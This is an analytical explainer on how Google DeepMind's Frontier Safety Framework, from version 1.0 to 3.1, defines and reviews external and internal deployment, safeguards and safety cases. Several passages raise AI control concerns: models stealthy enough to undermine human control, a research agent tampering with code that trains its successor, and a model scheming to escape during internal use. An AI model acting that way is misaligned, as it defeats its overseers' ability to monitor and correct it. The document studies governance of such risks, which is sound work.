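# External and internal deployment in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 to 2026

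## The framework, its versions and the settings in which a model can be used

The Frontier Safety Framework sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, tests its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards it applies when it finds them. The first version appeared in May 2024 and the fourth, numbered 3.1, in April 2026. Google writes the rules and decides for itself whether its models meet them.

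Several AI companies began voluntarily publishing frameworks of this kind in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 METR, the research organisation that had introduced the idea, counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Legislators have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with such a framework, but the developer describes its own thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to meet such obligations. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), the newsletter frontierrisk, whose writers work at the research centre GovAI, saw no sign that Google had done the same. The wording of Google's definitions therefore probably matters more than it would in a purely voluntary pledge.

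Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies only to "frontier" models, meaning models whose general abilities to reason and to act on tasks come near or exceed those of Google's other models. Successive versions of a model count as one model if their abilities stem mainly from the same original training run. The framework also covers only some harms, and Google deals with other risks through its AI Principles and wider safety practices.

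### Capability levels and early warnings

Google built the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which a model, without added safeguards, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities the model would need to play a role. One CCL in version 3.1 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

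The phrase "without added safeguards" means that a model may have reached the CCL even if it refuses every question about nerve agents. Refusal is itself a safeguard, and the CCL describes what the model could do if somebody got past it.

Google's CCLs cover either misuse or ML research. Misuse CCLs concern harm that people do with a model, and version 3.1 has one each for weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. ML research CCLs concern a model's ability to speed up or automate machine learning research and development, and version 3.1 has two. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google worries that such a model could weaken society's ability to manage every other AI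 risk. This harm is less direct than a cyber attack and harder to trace to a single user.

In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. It has defined two TCLs, one for weapons and one for a model stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. frontierrisk welcomed the new tier but pointed out that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, even though this is almost the only difference between the weapons TCL and the weapons CCL.

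Google tests its models at intervals, so a model could reach a CCL between tests. An alert threshold, set somewhat below a CCL, gives early warning and prompts Google to draw up a response plan. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the intended margin most clearly. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to design the tests so that a model would pass them before it came within one such interval of a CCL.

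Google might, for example, set the alert threshold for cyber attacks at a certain score on a series of simulated break-ins. If a new model reached that score, Google's staff, with outside experts if needed, would judge how close the model was to the CCL and prepare safeguards. If they found that it was still far off, version 3.1 would allow them to move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it makes the warning level depend on the judgement of the people it is meant to warn.

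### Safeguards, safety cases and review

Google has two kinds of safeguard for a model that nears or reaches a CCL. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft and tampering. They include hardened interfaces to unreleased models and strict control over which employees can access the weights. Google recommends a security level for each CCL, using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. In version 3.1, it recommends "Security Level 2+" for the misuse CCLs and levels 3 and 4 for the ML research CCLs. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

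Deployment mitigations are safeguards on a model in use. Google may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations, close the accounts of abusers, verify who its users are or pay outsiders to report weaknesses. These measures work only while Google controls access. A thief who copied the weights could remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring, so Google treats security as a precondition for the other safeguards. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) acknowledged in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced version 1.0, that both security and deployment mitigations may slow innovation and make capabilities less widely accessible.

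Since version 2.0, Google has mainly used safety cases to decide whether deployment mitigations are good enough. A safety case is an argument, which others can check, that safeguards have reduced the severe risks tied to a CCL to an acceptable level. For a model that has reached the cyber CCL, Google might argue that red-teamers, who look for weaknesses by attacking the model, rarely got it to assist with an attack, that monitoring caught most of the attempts that succeeded, and that past data indicate few users try. It would then conclude that the planned release will add little to the likelihood of a severe attack.

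Google also allows itself to conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a competitor already offers the public an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This reasoning holds for the marginal effect of one release, but it ties Google's standard to that of its least careful rival, and several companies could each reason this way about the others.

Deployment review here means the internal approval required before a given kind of deployment. Google's staff build and test the safeguards and write the safety case, and a governance body inside the company must judge the case adequate before the deployment can go ahead. Google then updates the case as new evidence comes in. Version 3.1 placed the safety case inside a broader "residual risk assessment", an estimate of the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. A model that has reached only a TCL needs that assessment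 but no safety case.

Outsiders know little about who decides. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) named three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve response plans. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer only to "the appropriate governance function". frontierrisk criticised version 3.1 for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google acknowledges in versions 3.0 and 3.1 that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

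### The four versions

Google has published four versions in 23 months.

| Version | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | The first CCLs, with graded levels of security and deployment mitigations |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | A recommended security level for each CCL, a review procedure based on safety cases, and a first approach to models that deliberately undermine human control |
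| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A CCL for harmful manipulation, and review of large-scale internal deployments for ML research CCLs |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | TCLs, Security Level 2+, a single domain for ML research and misalignment, and a glossary |

In version 1.0, Google graded its deployment mitigations, and only the stricter grades included a safety case. Version 2.0 changed the review procedure because, according to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company had come to believe that all critical capabilities deserve the more thorough treatment.

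Version 3.1 appears to be still in force. Google DeepMind's web page on the framework lists the same four versions and dates, with 3.1 as the newest, and the trade journalist Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found no later version on 23 September 2026. Google also used the vocabulary of version 3.1 in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced a week later. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes a passage in which Google wrote that it could not rule out that the model, before safeguards, was approaching the cyber CCL, the weapons CCL (for biological information) and the TCL for stealth.

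### Eight access settings

A company can make a model available in many ways, and the kinds of deployment in the four versions of Google's framework cover different parts of that range. Eight settings, from the training cluster to a model file that anyone can download, are enough to compare them.

1. Training and further development: Google holds the weights, and only the staff who are building the model, together with their automated tests, can run it.
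2. Testing by outside evaluators: Google holds the weights and gives specialists from another organisation limited access, so that they can look for dangerous abilities.
3. Ordinary use by staff: Google holds the weights, and its employees can use the model for everyday work such as drafting documents or writing code.
4. Internal use for AI research or security work: Google holds the weights, and employees can use the model to automate machine learning research or to build the systems that protect the company.
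5. Release to trusted testers: Google holds the weights, and a small group of outsiders whom it has chosen can use the model.
6. Public preview or experimental release: Google holds the weights, and members of the public can use the model under a label that marks it as unfinished, sometimes with limits on how much they use it.
7. General availability: Google holds the weights, and customers can build the model into their own products without significant restrictions on who they are or what they do with it.
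8. Release of the weights: anyone who downloads the weights holds a copy of the model and can run or alter it where Google can neither monitor nor withdraw it.

A model need not pass through all eight settings, and it can be in several at once. Gemini 4 Argon was first made available outside Google in the fifth setting. On 30 September 2026 Google gave it to a limited group and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

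The list is ordered by how many people can use the model and how far removed they are from Google. The risk of misuse also rises roughly in this order. A thousand vetted testers are less likely than the whole public to include a would-be attacker, and Google counts a release's small scale in its favour when it weighs a safety case.

With the ML research CCLs, the danger may be a model that speeds up AI development beyond anyone's control or tampers with the systems around it. In that case the fourth setting may be the riskiest, even though every user is a Google employee. A research agent inside the company may have the opportunity every day to alter the code that trains its successor, while a chatbot that answers the public has little opportunity to do so. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that large-scale internal deployments at the advanced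 ML research CCLs "can also pose risk", and gave this as the reason for reviewing them.

### Why the word "deployment" matters

A rule that applies "before deployment" covers only what counts as deployment. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January. Its engineers start using the model in February, trusted testers receive it in April, a public preview opens in May and general availability follows in July. The company has promised not to deploy any model at a CCL until a governance body has approved its safety case.

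If deployment means general availability, the approval may come as late as July, when the public has already been able to use the model for two months. If it means any release outside the company, the approval must come by April, and if it includes internal use, by February. The company could keep its promise under any of these readings, and someone who saw only the sentence about prior approval could not tell which one applied.

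Security mitigations depend less on what counts as "deployment", since a thief can steal the weights of a model that nobody has released. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reflects this by making adequate security a condition for further development as well as for deployment, while its condition about deployment mitigations explicitly exempts further development.

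Google has defined its deployment terms gradually. In version 2.0, it explained "general availability deployment" in a footnote. Version 3.0 introduced "external" and "large scale internal" deployments without defining either, so an outsider could not tell whether a model used every day by two hundred Google engineers was deployed at large scale. The glossary in version 3.1 defines an external deployment as a "release" of the model to people outside Google, and an internal deployment as a "release" to Google's own employees.

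## Version 1.0: graded deployment levels and the first mention of internal use

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind listed seven CCLs in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. It described its safeguards separately, in a table of deployment mitigations and a table of security mitigations, each with levels starting at 0, the "status quo". The CCLs also had level numbers, but these did not correspond to the mitigation levels. For example, a model that reached "Bio amateur enablement level 1" did not automatically need deployment level 1.

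Google framed all seven CCLs as risks of misuse, including the two for machine learning research. One of those two described a model that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Google worried that somebody would mismanage such a model and that malicious actors would use it to build their own advanced AI. This focus on misuse by people also shaped what Google wrote about its own staff.

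### The four deployment levels

The deployment levels applied to a model and its descendants, such as later fine-tuned versions. Level 0 consisted of safety training and filters against general misuse.

At Level 1, Google would add safeguards against the dangerous capability. If a model could help an amateur make a known pathogen, for example, Google would train it to refuse the relevant requests, filter and detect attempts to misuse it, and have procedures ready for responding to them. The industry already used these safeguards, and Google would apply them "where appropriate". Red-teamers would periodically attack the model to test whether the safeguards were adequate, but Google did not make release conditional on their findings.

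At Level 2, Google would deploy a model only after a red team had confirmed that its safeguards met a target. Google would first write a safety case that considered the model's capability and the setting in which people would use it. It would then derive the target from the safety case, aiming to keep the number of incidents below a limit fixed in advance. The safeguards themselves would be much like those of Level 1. For example, if Google decided that the model must not give outsiders serious help with a pathogen more than five times a year, and the red team's success rate implied fifty, the release would have to wait. Google would choose the limit and did not promise to publish it.

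At Level 3, Google would need high confidence that nobody could access the capability. It acknowledged that the technical means of achieving this were "currently an open research problem". A model that needed Level 3 would presumably have had to stay inside the company, with Google's employees as its only users, until somebody solved that problem.

### Where internal use appears

Google did not mention its staff in its descriptions of Levels 0 and 1. At Level 2 it called for "some protection against inappropriate internal access of the critical capability", and gave as examples Security Level 2 and automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. At Level 3 it called for "highly restricted and monitored internal use" and high security.

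The phrase "large-scale internal deployments" entered the framework in May 2024, sixteen months before version 3.0 made such deployments subject to review. Version 1.0 gave it as one example of one kind of protection, and Google did not explain how many users would make a deployment large-scale or what the monitoring should look for. Version 2.0 removed both the phrase and the table.

Monitoring and logging would also have differed from the safeguards for outside users because neither requires anyone to approve a deployment beforehand. Monitoring software can flag an employee's suspicious request, and a log lets an investigator review it later. At Level 2, an outside release had to wait for the red team, but Google's engineers could apparently have started work with the same model while software monitored their requests. At Level 3, Google would also limit who could use the model, but it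 named no approval step there either.

The day after the framework appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024) that Google had not specified whether "deployment" included internal deployment. Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers, replied in the comments that the word meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, because most AI researchers use it that way. He said that Google had addressed internal use in Level 2, and that the machine learning research CCLs would require more thought about it.

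Google did not always use "deployment" that way in the document itself. It defined the lower research CCL as the ability to significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory "if deployed widely", where "deployed" must include use by the laboratory's own researchers. Under Shah's reading, a model that had reached this CCL could have written code for every team at Google without counting as deployed, so Google's promise about deployment mitigations would not have covered it. The internal protections in the table would have applied only if Google had chosen Level 2 or 3 for that model.

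Stein-Perlman accepted the clarification but replied that "internal access" still sounded like misuse by people. He was more worried that a model might scheme and escape while a company used it to develop AI. Shah agreed that the deployment mitigations dealt only with misuse. He said the team had started with misuse because it expected those risks to appear first, and that protecting against misaligned models would need further work. The Level 2 monitoring might have caught a misbehaving model as well as a misbehaving employee, but it was not designed to catch models.

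Others in the discussion doubted that any laboratory would refrain from using a model internally once it could do AI research autonomously. One of them thought that a company could use such models with countermeasures and still keep the risk down. If that is right, monitoring of the kind in Level 2 matters more than the tight restriction in Level 3, though a company would need much more than logs.

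### Who could reach the weights

Google graded the security table's five levels mainly by how hard it would be for an employee, or a thief with an employee's account, to obtain the raw weights.

| Security level in version 1.0 | Access to the weights | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Standard industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication and basic access limits | None given |
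| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models; development models kept apart from production models | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, except for a business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers can reach models only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging | 4 |
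| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights, even together with a colleague | 5 |

Version 1.0 numbers its security levels differently from later versions. Its Security Level 2 corresponds roughly to RAND's levels 3 and 4, so it is stricter than the "Security Level 2+" of version 3.1, which follows RAND's numbering.

The security levels protected model weights against theft but did little to govern internal use, because employees can use a model without access to its weights. Google could have secured the weights at Level 4 while thousands of staff sent the model requests through an internal tool every day. The two tables overlapped at deployment level 2, where Google listed Security Level 2 among the protections against inappropriate internal access.

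Stein-Perlman was disappointed that some employees could still access the weights on their own at every level except the highest, almost a year after Anthropic had said that it was introducing two-party control. Shah doubted that Anthropic's measure would achieve that much. He argued that anyone who rents computing power from a cloud provider has to trust the provider not to look, and that the cryptographic alternatives are very expensive. He also said that Google had left some of RAND's level 3 protections, including a programme against insider threats, out of the table because it already had them.

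### What Google had bound itself to do

Google DeepMind called the deployment measures "illustrative" and wrote that it would need to tailor them to different uses and risks. This was because harmful requests can be hard to tell from beneficial ones, and the danger of a capability varies with who can use it. Google also did not assign a deployment or security level to any CCL, leaving that until it understood the risks better.

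Version 1.0 would have allowed Google to choose Level 1, 2 or 3 for a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. At Level 1, Google could have released the model with the usual industry safeguards. At Level 2, it would have held the model back until a red team was satisfied, and at Level 3 it would have kept the capability from everyone outside the company. When a model passed the early warning tests, Google would "formulate a response plan", which would presumably include the choice of level.

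The timetable was also loose. Google aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to materialise. Until then it was running a pilot.

In the firmest passage, Google wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" if a model passed the tests before suitable safeguards were ready. This was meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google did not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate deployment mitigations.

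This constrains Google, but how much depends largely on the second "or". Google's example of an additional protocol was more precise early warning tests. A warning could therefore lead to a better test and did not oblige Google to stop anything, as with the movable alert thresholds of version 3.1.

"Appropriate" had no fixed meaning, because the framework did not assign a level to any CCL. An outsider could have recognised only a gross breach, such as the release of a model at a CCL with nothing beyond the ordinary filters, and only if they knew that the model had reached the CCL. Google had not promised to announce this, and was still "exploring" internal policies on whom to alert.

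### Plans or commitments

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that Google made no commitments. He wrote that Google used the word "aim" a lot and never used the word "commit". He thought it helpful for companies to publish their plans, but did not think Google deserved much credit for plans it had not promised to carry out. He also thought that, apart from the testing schedule, the framework was too imprecise to commit to, because it did not specify what Google would do in response to a test result. He suspected that Google had hurried to publish before the Seoul summit the following week, and he had heard that its safety team had more detailed plans.

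In *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, the journalist Albergotti (2024) thought the document was light on technical detail about how the evaluations would work. He concluded that nobody really knew whether the technology was good enough to make the framework a success.

In the announcement, Dragan and colleagues had already called the framework "exploratory" and the research behind it nascent, and said they expected the framework to change significantly as Google learned from using it. Shah told Stein-Perlman that the team preferred to try the framework out and fix any problems before turning it into commitments. Later that year Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, conceded that the critics had described it accurately. They wrote that what ultimately mattered was whether Google did the work, and cited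 its published tests of Gemini 1.5, which they considered sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They also noted that Google runs many different deployments of its frontier models, whereas a smaller company might have one chatbot and one interface for developers. That probably made it harder to settle on one set of safeguards for each CCL.

The tests of Gemini 1.5 are good evidence that Google was carrying out the evaluation half of its plan. They provide little evidence about the other half, the safeguards, because a model that is nowhere near a CCL does not test them. One reader, commenting on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* on the forum LessWrong, called the promise of an unspecified response plan "a baseline of zero". The reader also asked what Google would have to learn before it could make commitments, and argued that immature science was a better reason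 not to build dangerous systems than not to make promises about them.

Immature science explains why Google had not matched safeguards to CCLs, since nobody can tell which safeguard is enough without measuring how well it holds up. It does not explain why Google left "deployment" undefined, because defining the term required a decision rather than research. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic's policy already treated internal deployment like external deployment. Two weeks earlier, one participant in the discussion had advised a senior DeepMind employee to clarify how the company's deployment commitments related to internal use.

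METR read the document more generously. The August 2024 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted Google's framework among three "detailed public commitments", with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and listed the passage about putting work on hold under the heading of conditions for halting development and deployment. Google had thanked METR for contributing expertise to the framework, so METR was not a complete outsider. In METR's excerpts, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause" scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet its safety procedures, and OpenAI ruled out deploying any model above a stated risk score. Google set a comparable goal but left itself more ways to meet it.

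*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later made similar complaints about the industry as a whole. It compared twelve companies and found that discretionary language limited what regulators could verify, and that deferring specifications limited what anyone could assess before the risks materialised. On this evidence, the frameworks may help companies improve their own risk management more than they help outsiders hold them to account.

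In February 2025, Google DeepMind reported that it had used the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0. Version 2.0 of the framework, published the same day, dropped the four deployment levels. Google had never publicly assigned any of them to a CCL.

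## External release: from general availability to any release outside Google

In version 2.0, Google replaced the four deployment levels with a single procedure for models that reached a CCL. It has since kept the outline of that procedure but changed which releases must wait for approval. That determines whether outsiders can use a dangerous model before anyone has approved its safeguards.

### The three steps in version 2.0

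Google DeepMind applied the procedure to the misuse CCLs, which in version 2.0 still included the CCLs for machine learning research.

1. Google builds safeguards against the dangerous capability and writes a safety case for them. Its staff train the model to refuse, add filters and prepare responses to misuse. They test how well these measures hold up and improve them. The safety case considers factors such as how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be.
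2. A corporate governance body reviews the safety case. A general availability deployment can go ahead only after that body has found the case adequate for each CCL the model has reached.
3. After release, Google updates the safety case through red-teaming and as its understanding of the threats changes. It may update the safeguards too.

Suppose a model can help a poorly funded group turn published laboratory protocols into a weapon. In tests it refuses 98 of 100 direct requests, but only 60 of 100 when the tester poses as a vaccine researcher. Google would retrain the model, perhaps add a filter for the most dangerous protocols, and repeat the tests. It would then send the governance body the results and an estimate of how many people are likely to attempt this kind of misuse. If a red team later found that requests in another language got past the filter, Google would revise the safety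 case.

Google promised to apply this procedure to any model that reached a CCL, whoever was using it. The procedure required approval only before general availability and set no earlier deadline for finishing the safeguards. People outside Google could therefore have used such a model while its safety case was still a draft.

One earlier check applied when a model reached an alert threshold. Governance bodies had to approve Google's response plan, and Google wrote that such a plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate safeguards were ready. A council could have stopped a preview this way, but it had no duty to order a pause, and it would have been approving planned safeguards before anyone had shown that they worked. Version 3.0 omits both the passage about a hold and the approval of response plans.

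### What counted as general availability

In a footnote, Google defined general availability deployments as public deployments that are "intended for production use" and come "without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions". Google needed approval only for releases that met all of these conditions.

A trial with chosen customers did not qualify, because it was not public. Google could say that a public preview was not intended for production, meaning the everyday running of a customer's business. A service open only to verified hospitals restricted who could use it. Google did not explain when a restriction became significant, so it is unclear whether a daily limit on free requests would have excluded a release from the definition.

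Software companies use "general availability" for the point at which customers can rely on a product and expect support for it. An attacker can get help with a pathogen from an unreliable preview, so the risk of misuse begins when outsiders can first send the model requests. The definition also did not depend on the number of users, so it could include a finished product with a thousand users but exclude a preview with ten million.

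### What Google kept from Level 2

Google explained in another footnote that it had derived the procedure from Deployment Level 2 of version 1.0. It considered the procedure worth applying to all CCLs and argued that the procedure extended naturally to the risks for which Level 3 would have required preventing access altogether. Google DeepMind called the new approach "more rigorous" when it announced version 2.0.

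The revised process was stricter in one respect because it removed the option of Level 1, which had required no approval before release. But it also loosened parts of Level 2. Version 1.0 had required Level 2 safeguards to meet a target before release, whereas the revised process left the decision to a governance body's judgement. Google mentioned red-teaming only in the step after release, though the "assurance evaluations" in the first step could have included it.

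The range of releases that needed approval probably shrank as well. If "deployment" in version 1.0 meant external deployment, as Rohin Shah had said, a Level 2 model could not have gone to any outside users, including preview users, before it passed the red team. In version 2.0, only general availability needed approval. Google never assigned Level 2 to any CCL, so the stricter rule in version 1.0 had no practical effect.

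Google also dropped the protections against internal misuse in Levels 2 and 3, including the monitoring of large-scale internal deployments. In a footnote, Google explains why it extended the Level 2 procedure to every CCL, but not why it dropped these protections.

This weakens the claim that the procedure extends naturally to Level 3 risks. If a capability is too dangerous for anyone to have, a governance body can keep the model from general availability by rejecting every safety case. But preview users and employees could still have had access to the capability, because the review did not cover them.

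### Version 3.0: any external deployment

In September 2025, Google DeepMind rewrote the second step to allow "external deployments" of a model at a CCL only after the governance function had found the safety case adequate. It removed the term "general availability" and its conditions, so public previews and trials with selected customers now needed approval in advance. The rule also covered the ML research CCLs, which Google had moved out of the misuse group, and for those CCLs it applied to large-scale internal deployments as well.

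Google also defined "adequate" for the first time. The governance function would accept the safeguards if evidence suggested they had reduced the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. This is more informative than version 2.0, although Google still decides what is acceptable.

Version 3.0 loosened the third step in one way and tightened it in another. In version 2.0, Google had written that it "will" update the safety case after release. In version 3.0, it wrote that it "may" do so if monitoring of the released model showed a need, but it added that any material update would go back to the governance function for review.

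Google did not define "external". In its ordinary sense, the word covers any release to outsiders, including a small one. The rule is less clear when outsiders help to build the model. Google required adequate deployment mitigations for misuse CCLs "only for external deployment, not further development", so a company that commissions a partner to try out an early version could call this further development.

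Google's summary of when it would accept a risk also said that it would accept a model at a misuse CCL if, "for example", certain conditions held. This wording suggested that there might be other grounds for acceptance, and Google removed "for example" in version 3.1.

### What can lower the bar

Google widened the rule in version 3.0 and also gave its staff more arguments for meeting it. In version 2.0 it had told them to consider the likelihood and consequences of misuse, without going into detail. In version 3.0 it listed five factors that a safety case for a misuse CCL "could take into account":

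- how far the safeguards have reduced the risk;
- how likely and how harmful misuse would be, whether the model might become more capable after the assessment, and whether someone might get round the safeguards or disable them;
- the scope of the deployment;
- the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models;
- how often related events have happened in the past, and how severe they were.

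Google kept this list in version 3.1 with small changes. Some of the factors can raise the standard as well as lower it. For example, the safeguards have to be stronger if data show that people often try to misuse models at this CCL. The third and fourth factors, however, can make a release acceptable without any improvement to its safeguards.

As an example of how scope matters, Google says that small and private deployments "may pose substantially less risk" than large or public ones. Some deployments are only one of the two. A public trial capped at a thousand sign-ups is small but not private, and a release to every corporate customer of Google's cloud service is private but not small. Google does not say how to judge such cases, and it gives no number for "small".

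Google words the comparison with rival models in two ways. Its list of factors gives the example of a publicly deployed model that has reached the same CCL and has less effective safeguards against misuse. Its summary requires only that other models be "similarly capable and have few mitigations". The first wording is stricter and harder to apply, because other companies use their own thresholds and Google would have to judge for itself whether a competitor's model had reached a Google CCL.

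In the corresponding list for the ML research CCLs, Google considers the model's own propensity for harmful behaviour instead of rival models. This makes sense for misalignment, because a Google model that might tamper with the systems around it is no less dangerous when a model elsewhere has weaker safeguards. The list does include scope, though the number of users is a poor guide to what an autonomous research system might do.

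### Version 3.1: two definitions and a footnote

In the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind defined external deployment to include both general-purpose releases to the public and "low-risk external deployments", which are small, private releases restricted to particular outside groups or organisations. A trial with trusted testers is therefore an external deployment.

"Low-risk" in this definition describes the size and privacy of the release, not the model. A release to fifty outsiders would meet the definition even if the model could help build a nerve agent and had no safeguards. The definition does not exempt such a release from review. A governance function must still find the remaining risk acceptable before Google externally deploys any model at a CCL or a TCL, and a model at a CCL also needs a safety case.

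Google says that it tests a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before the first external deployment. A footnote lets it skip these tests for low-risk external deployments, such as those "to a small number of trusted testers", but only if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable "even if the model has reached a T/CCL" (either a TCL or a CCL).

The condition requires a review even when a model goes only to trusted testers. The governance function must decide before the release, and it must treat the model as if it were dangerous. Unless somebody has measured the model's capabilities, Google cannot justify the release by arguing that the model is not capable enough to help with an attack.

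The bracket at the end of the footnote, "including with a safety case where a CCL has been reached", is harder to interpret. On a strict reading, staff must write a safety case for the supposed CCL even though nobody knows whether the model has reached it. On a looser reading, they need one only if Google already knows that the model is at a CCL. Skipping the tests would then often mean skipping the safety case too, since the tests are the main way to find out. The strict reading fits better with the words "even if", but Google gives no example to confirm it.

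As frontierrisk noted, version 3.1 is the only version that Google published without a press release. The change log mentions a glossary and more detail on the risk management process, and Rijo called these changes editorial. But the definitions and the footnote affect which tests Google must run before it gives outsiders a new model.

### Five hundred testers

Suppose Google has a model that has reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It selects 500 biologists and engineers from universities and companies, checks their identities and lets them use the model through a website for two months, while keeping the weights itself. In version 2.0 of the framework, the CCL describes a model that could significantly help poorly resourced people cause mass casualties, while in version 3.0 it describes one that could help people with low to medium resources cause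 severe harm. The model meets both descriptions.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of release | Not a general availability deployment | External deployment | Low-risk external deployment, if 500 counts as small |
| Safeguards and safety case | Needed, with no deadline before testers start | Needed before testers start | Needed before testers start |
| Approval before testers start | Only of the earlier response plan | Of the safety case | Of the remaining risk, including the safety case |
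| Dangerous-capability tests before testers start | Regular tests, with no link to the release | Needed | Google may skip them on the footnote's condition |
| Recommended security for the weights | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level 2+ |

Under version 2.0, the 500 testers could start work while Google's staff were still improving the safeguards. Google would need the governance body to approve a safety case only before making the model generally available, so in the meantime it could also open the site to everyone as an experimental preview without that approval.

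Under version 3.0, the governance function has to approve the safety case before any tester gets access. In the safety case, Google might argue that it has verified every tester, logs all conversations and will end access after two months, and that the model refuses most dangerous requests. It could add that a competitor already offers the public a similar model with weaker safeguards. These arguments might well be enough for a release to 500 testers even if they would not be enough for a public release.

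Under version 3.1 the outcome is much the same, because the footnote makes no difference when Google already knows that the model has reached the CCL. The footnote would matter if Google had just finished training a model and wanted to give it to the 500 testers before running its own tests. The governance function could allow this only if it found that the precautions would be sufficient for a model at the CCL. If tests had instead shown that the model had reached only the TCL for weapons, the function would have to approve the remaining risk but not a safety case. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 had no TCLs, so Google would not have needed approval for such a model.

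If Google then wants to open the model to the public, version 3.1 requires the governance function to assess the harm from "the proposed external deployment", so its approval for 500 testers does not cover a release to millions of users. The footnote's exception would not cover the public release either. It would be unreasonable to conclude that Google may never run the tests, even though it mentions testing only before the "first" external deployment, which was the trial.

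### Loophole or reasonable allowance

The charge that Google left itself a loophole fits version 2.0 best. Its definition did not depend on the size of a release, so even a very large preview could go ahead without an approved safety case. General availability also affected what Google published. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that critics accused Google of breaking public commitments when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the next detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. That dispute was about reporting and does not show that the model had reached a CCL, but it does show that the timing of a detailed report can depend on a milestone whose date the company chooses.

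The argument for small releases is that fewer people can do less harm, and an example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that one user in a million would seriously try to build a weapon with the model, and that safeguards stop 99% of them. A public release to 50 million users would include 50 attackers, of whom an average of 0.5 would get past the safeguards. A release to 500 users would include an average of 0.0005 attackers at the same rate. Even if Google removed all the safeguards for those 500 users, the expected number of attackers able to misuse the model would be a thousand times smaller than in the public release.

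Small trials can also make a later public release safer. Testers find ways round the safeguards that Google's staff did not think of, and a safety case that draws on real users' behaviour is better than one based only on laboratory tests. If Google had to finish a perfect safety case before any outsider used the model, it would lose some of this evidence.

The calculation assumes that testers are no more likely to be attackers than anyone else. Vetting should make them less likely, but someone who badly wants the model will try to become a tester or steal a tester's account. A single attacker among the 500 with unguarded access would be worse than the half an attacker in the public release. The two releases would be equally dangerous if one in a thousand testers were an attacker.

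Google sometimes gives small groups weaker safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google said it would release Gemini 4 Argon to trusted defenders and its own teams without cyber guardrails. This makes sense because defenders who find and repair flaws need abilities that a filter against attackers would block. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes a programme called Fairwind that gives selected customers, government agencies and security companies access to advanced Gemini models for such work. But without guardrails, the safety of a release depends mostly on who is in the group, and a safety case that relied on the model's refusals would no longer apply.

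It is better to require less evidence for a small release but still require approval beforehand, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 do roughly this. Version 2.0 required no approved safety case for private trials or for previews that Google did not intend for production use, however many people used them. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks goes further, with a single process for deciding whether to proceed with development, release or use.

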